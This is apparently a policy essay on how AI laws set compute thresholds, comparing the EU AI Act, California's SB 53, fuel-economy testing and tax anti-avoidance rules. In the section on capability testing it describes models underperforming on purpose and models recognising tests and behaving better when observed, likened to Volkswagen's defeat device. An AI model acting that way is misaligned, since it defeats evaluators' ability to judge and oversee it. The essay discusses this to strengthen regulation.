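Covering too many developers wastes money, while covering too few can leave a dangerous model without safeguards. Suppose the lower line brings in 50 developers whose models pose no unusual danger, and each spends $2 million a year on compliance, for a total waste of $100 million a year. The lower line is still worth that cost if it reduces the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by ten percentage points, or of a $100 billion disaster by a tenth of a point. The first seems implausible for a law that mostly requires reports and assessments, but the second is believable if outside evaluators can make developers fix what they find. The case for 10^25 therefore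 depends on very large disasters being possible and on the law's duties being strong enough to prevent some of them.

### The frontier or the danger level?

Sacks and Anthropic also disagree about what the line is for. Sacks wants it to pick out the few most advanced models at any time, while Anthropic wants it to mark the point where models may become dangerous. Either purpose might have justified 10^26 when President Biden's order introduced that number in 2023, but as technology improves, Sacks's purpose requires raising the line and Anthropic's requires lowering it.

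Suppose that each year the largest training runs grow fourfold and better methods cut the compute needed for any given ability to a third of what it was. If the threshold for frontier models and the threshold for dangerous abilities both start at 10^26, after two years the first should be at 1.6 × 10^27 and the second at about 1.1 × 10^25. These are 144 times apart, so no single threshold can serve both purposes.

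Existing laws tend to define their scope relative to the frontier. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to keep its definition at the frontier of AI development. An official following these provisions literally would usually raise the threshold. But a model does not become less dangerous when a more capable one appears elsewhere, so in a law meant to prevent catastrophes, there is better reason to lower the threshold and use a size test to limit the burden on small companies.

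A legislature that wants to track the frontier could set a threshold that moves without an agency having to update it. Kumar and Manning also modelled a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run to date, and estimated that it would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But regulators would need to know the size of the largest run, which developers often keep secret, and one company could change which of its competitors' models the law covers. If a developer trained a model with 10^28 operations, the threshold would rise to 10^27, and competitors' models could no longer be covered even though they hadn't changed.

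## Would a different kind of trigger be harder to game?

A compute threshold is easiest to game when the regulator has no power over models that the threshold misclassifies. The most promising change is to keep the threshold but let the regulator add models below it and exempt models above it, as the EU partly does. Other kinds of trigger would solve some problems but create others.

| Trigger | What it measures | Who can manipulate it | Cost to run |
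|---|---|---|---|
| Compute filter, then closer assessment | Operations, then evidence about the model | The developer, though a regulator can overrule the result | Low, except for disputed models |
| Capability test | Performance on chosen tasks | The developer, the tester and possibly the model | High for every model tested |
| Duties that rise with compute | Operations | The developer, but each trick saves little | Low per developer, with more developers reporting |
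| Relative rule or named list | Rank against rivals | Rivals, and anyone who can influence the list | Moderate, because it needs rivals' private data |

### A filter with a closer look behind it

Heim and Koessler propose using compute as a first filter. Crossing a compute threshold would trigger notification, testing and some precautions, such as protecting the model's parameters from theft. If the model then proved harmless in tests, the developer could drop the precautions. Heim and Koessler's ratings of possible metrics show why they put compute first.

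| Metric | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium |

These are first-pass judgements, and the "high" rating for how hard compute is to circumvent seems too favourable now that distillation and reasoning training can achieve so much with few counted operations. The number of users does well on the last two measures, but a developer learns it only after release, so it can't be used to identify a dangerous model that someone steals before then.

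A filter also reduces gaming by making it less expensive to cross the threshold. In the earlier example, where 10^26 operations cost $100 million, duties costing $5 million made it worthwhile to trim any run planned at up to 1.33 × 10^26 operations. If crossing the threshold meant only $50,000 of paperwork, trimming would be worthwhile only up to about 1.03 × 10^26.

But a developer will also consider the duties that may follow the paperwork. If half the models that pass the filter face the $5 million duties, crossing the line has an expected cost of about $2.5 million, and trimming a model to stay under the line is worthwhile up to about 1.23 × 10^26. A filter therefore works much better if the regulator can also assess models below it.

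### Rebuttal and designation in the EU

The AI Act has both corrections. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes above 10^25 FLOP, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider of a model above that threshold can try to rebut the presumption by arguing, when it notifies the Commission, that the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out.

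The Commission can designate a model below the line on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the model's size, training data, compute, capabilities and number of users. Heim and Koessler note that, under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it has 10,000 registered business users. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only if it gives new reasons.

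Designation could cover the distilled model from the earlier example, which stayed just under 10^25 FLOP by learning from a much larger teacher. The developer would then have gained nothing by keeping its compute count below the threshold.

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law for large online platforms, shows how such a procedure can work. The DMA presumes that a service is an important gateway to customers if its user numbers pass set thresholds, and the clause that lets companies rebut this presumption is worded almost identically to the AI Act's. In September 2023 the Commission accepted that Gmail and Outlook.com were not gateways even though they had passed the thresholds. It rejected similar arguments from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which challenged the decision in court and lost. In April 2024 the Commission designated Apple's iPad operating system as a gateway, even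 though it was below the thresholds, after investigating for nearly eight months.

The Commission has used both powers against very large companies. But in AI, a developer might replace a model before an eight-month investigation ends.

Rebuttal also gives developers a reason to test badly, because a provider that wants to show its model is weak benefits when evaluators don't try hard. The provider also holds most of the evidence. The Commission can run its own evaluations, but Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. If there are 54 to 86 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, as estimated earlier, that is roughly two models per person, without counting any models below the threshold.

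The European Commission takes a similar approach to its lower threshold, the one for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. The indicative figure is 10^23 FLOP, but a model trained with ten times that amount is outside the rules if it can only transcribe speech. A model trained with less compute than the indicative figure is still covered if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

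### Fuel use in the laboratory and on the road

A law could replace the compute threshold with a test of what each model can do. Fuel economy rules already work this way, since regulators measure a car's fuel use instead of estimating it from engine size. European carmakers still found many legal ways to get better test results without making their cars more efficient.

Until 2017, the EU used a laboratory test with gentle acceleration and long stretches at constant speed. Makers could test the lightest version of a car, start with a fully charged battery and declare a figure up to 4% below the one they had measured. The ICCT compared official figures with drivers' fuel records and found that real fuel use was about 9% higher than the official figure in 2001 and about 42% higher in 2015.

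Between 2001 and 2015, the official average for new cars fell from roughly 170 to 120 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, a cut of almost 30%. Adding the gap back gives about 185 grams in 2001 and 170 in 2015, a cut of only 8%. Some of the difference had causes other than gaming. Air conditioning, which the test left out, became more common, and technologies such as switching off the engine at a standstill save more in a test with many stops than on a motorway. But the test had hardly changed, so makers had years to learn which improvements scored well on it.

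The EU introduced a longer and faster test from September 2017, with stricter rules on the car's weight and equipment. Fuel monitors in cars registered in 2021 showed that petrol and diesel cars used about 20% more fuel than their new official figures. The new test had removed about half the gap between official and actual fuel use. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times their official figure, mainly because owners charged them much less often than the test assumed.

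Carmakers also had a reason to do badly in the new test. The EU planned to set later limits as percentage cuts from each maker's 2020 results, so a worse result that year would make the later limits easier to meet. In 2018 the European Commission reported that some makers had tested cars with flat batteries and with fuel-saving functions switched off. They had also declared figures averaging 4.5% higher than those they had measured. The EU removed the benefit of declaring higher figures by using measured ones for the baseline.

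### Testing what a model can do

The 2018 episode is the closer parallel for AI. Developers normally want high scores, but if a high score in hacking or biology triggers legal duties, they have a reason to want a low one. Heim and Koessler warn that a company could design a model to do poorly on a known benchmark while keeping the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The company could also choose among competing tests, because researchers have not agreed on standard ones.

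A legislature should welcome some ways of lowering the score. Removing dangerous material from the training data may make a model safer, while trimming compute to pass under a threshold may only make it cheaper. But it is difficult to tell whether an ability is missing or hidden. Testers can give the model a small amount of extra training on the task, and if its score jumps, the ability was probably there already. They can also compare results across subjects, since a model that leads the field in programming but fails at simple hacking would deserve further testing.

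A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. In 2025 and 2026, developers and government evaluators both reported that some frontier models often recognised, or at least suspected, that they were in a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected the official emissions test and cut pollution while it lasted. That was fraud by engineers, but a model may learn to do the same without anyone intending it.

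This matters most for tests of behaviour, such as whether a model will follow a harmful instruction, because a model that behaves well when observed may not do so in normal use. A test of ability needs only the model's best effort, so recognising the test affects the result less unless the model holds back. Testers cannot easily rule that out, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one. A capability trigger should therefore treat a high score as enough to bring a model under the law, but be much more cautious about exempting a model because of a low score.

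Even honest testing involves choices. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, points out that providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, which would let the regulator compare them across companies without dictating them. The EU's old fuel test had a similar weakness, because buyers saw the official figure but not the tyre pressures and battery charge used to produce it.

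Timing is the other drawback. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, notes that no one can reliably determine a model's capabilities before the model exists, so a developer could spend $100 million on training without knowing whether the law will apply. The article also notes that it is far easier to show through testing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one.

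### Duties that rise with compute

A legislature could keep compute as the measure but spread the duties across several thresholds, for the same reason that a sloping fuel economy target causes less wasteful redesign than a stepped one. The law journal article describes a tiered American bill from 2024, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. Developers of smaller models would have had to register them and run benchmarks, while developers of larger ones would have needed a safety plan and a permit before training.

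Tiers replace one large increase in duties with several smaller ones. Suppose the $5 million of duties in the example took effect in four equal parts, with the first at 10^26 operations and the second at 2 × 10^26. Trimming a run to avoid the first part would be worthwhile only if the run was planned at up to about 1.16 × 10^26 operations, and trimming to avoid the second only up to about 2.23 × 10^26. With more thresholds, more developers would be tempted to trim, but each would have less reason to change its plans.

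Duties that can vary in amount, such as a fee to fund the regulator or a minimum budget for outside testing, could follow a true slope, rising in proportion to compute. If a developer had to pay $5 million for every 10^26 operations, its computing would cost 5% more, and on the earlier assumptions it would plan a run about 5% smaller. No developer would cut a run by a quarter, as some would to avoid the single step. Counting errors would also matter less. The EU accepts estimates within 30%, and an error that large can determine whether a run crosses a threshold, but it would change a proportional fee by only 30%.

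Many duties don't divide so easily. A developer either reports an incident or doesn't, and half a safety framework is of little use. Graduated duties can still make sense if danger rises in jumps, as it may, since models sometimes gain an ability quite suddenly as they grow. Regulators don't know in advance where the jumps will come, and the chance that a model has passed one still rises with compute. The larger drawback is that developers well below today's thresholds would have to report their compute, although a regulator could also use those reports to see whether models were clustering just under a line.

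Legislators can also set separate thresholds for particular fields. Executive Order 14110 had a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", a thousandth of its general threshold. The word "primarily" would probably have caused the same trouble as it did in the definition of a passenger car. A developer could have added ordinary text until biological sequences were less than half of the data, without removing any sequences.

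### A moving definition or a list of names

A relative rule applies to whoever is ahead, for example the five developers that spend most on AI research. It is hard to game because a developer's position depends on what its rivals do. If the fifth company spends $3 billion and the sixth $2.5 billion, the fifth would have to cut more than $500 million to leave the group, and the sixth might cut its spending too. Cheaper chips also don't change the number of companies covered, so the regulator knows how many staff it needs.

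The rule's weakness is that it covers only five companies, however many are dangerous. If twelve developers can build a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, the rule exempts seven of them. A relative rule is better suited to a law meant to slow the race among leading developers, such as SB 27, than to one meant to prevent catastrophes from any source.

The Center for Data Innovation proposes a definition based on capabilities. Congress would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, to write the definition in consultation with the private sector and update it regularly. The think tank rightly objects that, under fixed thresholds, two models with identical abilities can face different rules because one developer used distillation and the other a large training run. Under its definition, both models would face the same rules.

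However, the proposal combines the two aims that divide Sacks and Anthropic. It would base the definition on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk and keep the category to a relatively small number of models. If dangerous abilities spread to fifty models, the agency would have to give up one aim or the other. Companies would also have more influence over a definition that officials keep rewriting with advice from those companies than over a number in a statute. Such a law should therefore state which aim comes first and require the agency to publish the companies' submissions.

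A more mechanical version would adjust compute for better methods, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. The law journal article cites research suggesting that improved algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. At that rate, a threshold of 10^26 operations set in 2023 would have to fall to about 6 × 10^24 three years later to cover equally capable models. Officials would still have to choose a performance test to measure the improvement, and a developer could argue for whichever test showed the least progress. Heim and Koessler recommend against using this adjusted measure in regulation for now.

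Publishing a list of names makes any of these designs easier to follow. The AI Act already requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, apart from confidential details. A list made by official decision is harder to avoid than a formula, but each addition requires evidence and invites a legal challenge. Companies can also lobby the officials who decide what goes on the list.

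### General rules against avoidance

Tax authorities have long dealt with people who follow a rule's wording but defeat its purpose. In 2010 Congress wrote the "economic substance" doctrine, which courts had developed over decades, into the American tax code. A transaction passes only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position apart from the tax saving and the taxpayer had a substantial purpose other than that saving. If it fails, the taxpayer loses the tax benefit and pays a penalty of 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if the transaction wasn't properly disclosed.

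A similar clause in an AI law would work well against artificial arrangements. If a developer split one training run between two subsidiaries and then merged the results, it would struggle to name any purpose except staying under the threshold. The clause could also cover tricks that the law's drafters had not foreseen.

The clause would do little about the simplest form of gaming. A developer that cuts a run from 1.1 × 10^26 to 9.5 × 10^25 operations saves about $15 million, which is a real economic change and an obvious business purpose. Distillation would also pass, because it makes models cheaper to run. The clause would mainly catch conduct that loses the developer money, such as paying more for uncounted synthetic data than the data saves on training.

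The drawback is that companies can't be sure in advance whether they comply. The tax code applies the doctrine wherever it is "relevant" but leaves courts to decide when that is, so a company can satisfy every specific provision and still lose years later. An honest AI developer just under a threshold might likewise have to keep records showing why it chose that size. Tax authorities often reduce this uncertainty by ruling on a plan in advance, and an AI regulator could do the same.

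A narrower clause covers fewer cases but provides more certainty. The DMA prohibits companies from splitting up their services to stay under its user thresholds, and an AI law could prohibit splitting a training run among affiliates or contractors for the same purpose. To enforce either kind of clause, a regulator has to know about models below the threshold. The law journal article reports proposals to monitor compute use below the threshold for signs of splitting or outsourcing.

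### In defence of a plain number

A fixed compute threshold still has an advantage over all this, because a developer can apply it with one multiplication before training begins. The AI Act's preamble also relies on this advantage, in the passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (late 2024) adds that the alternatives would hurt the small companies that critics of thresholds often want to protect. Without a threshold to filter out smaller models, every new model would need an expensive test for dangerous capabilities. If developers released 1,000 general-purpose models a year, testing them all at $200,000 each would cost $200 million, while testing only the 30 largest would cost $6 million. These figures are illustrative, but the ratio is realistic because nearly all models are far smaller than the leading ones.

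This is a strong argument for having a filter, but it supports relying on the filter alone less well. Transformer expected the most dangerous new abilities to appear first in the models with the most compute, and suggested a threshold between GPT-4's compute and what it anticipated for GPT-5. But GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer foresaw that reasoning models might cause this problem, and pointed to versions of SB 1047 that also covered models with capabilities similar to those above the threshold. It called this approach "a bit of a fudge", but thought fudges were sometimes necessary in such a fast-moving field.

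California's SB 53 has no such backstop, so a model trained with under 10^26 operations stays outside its rules for frontier models however capable it is. Legislators could add a power to designate individual models without giving up much certainty. Developers above the threshold would still know that the law covered them, and it would almost certainly not cover the thousands with small models. Only the few developers with highly capable models just below the threshold, who have the most to gain from gaming it, would be unsure whether the law applied to them.
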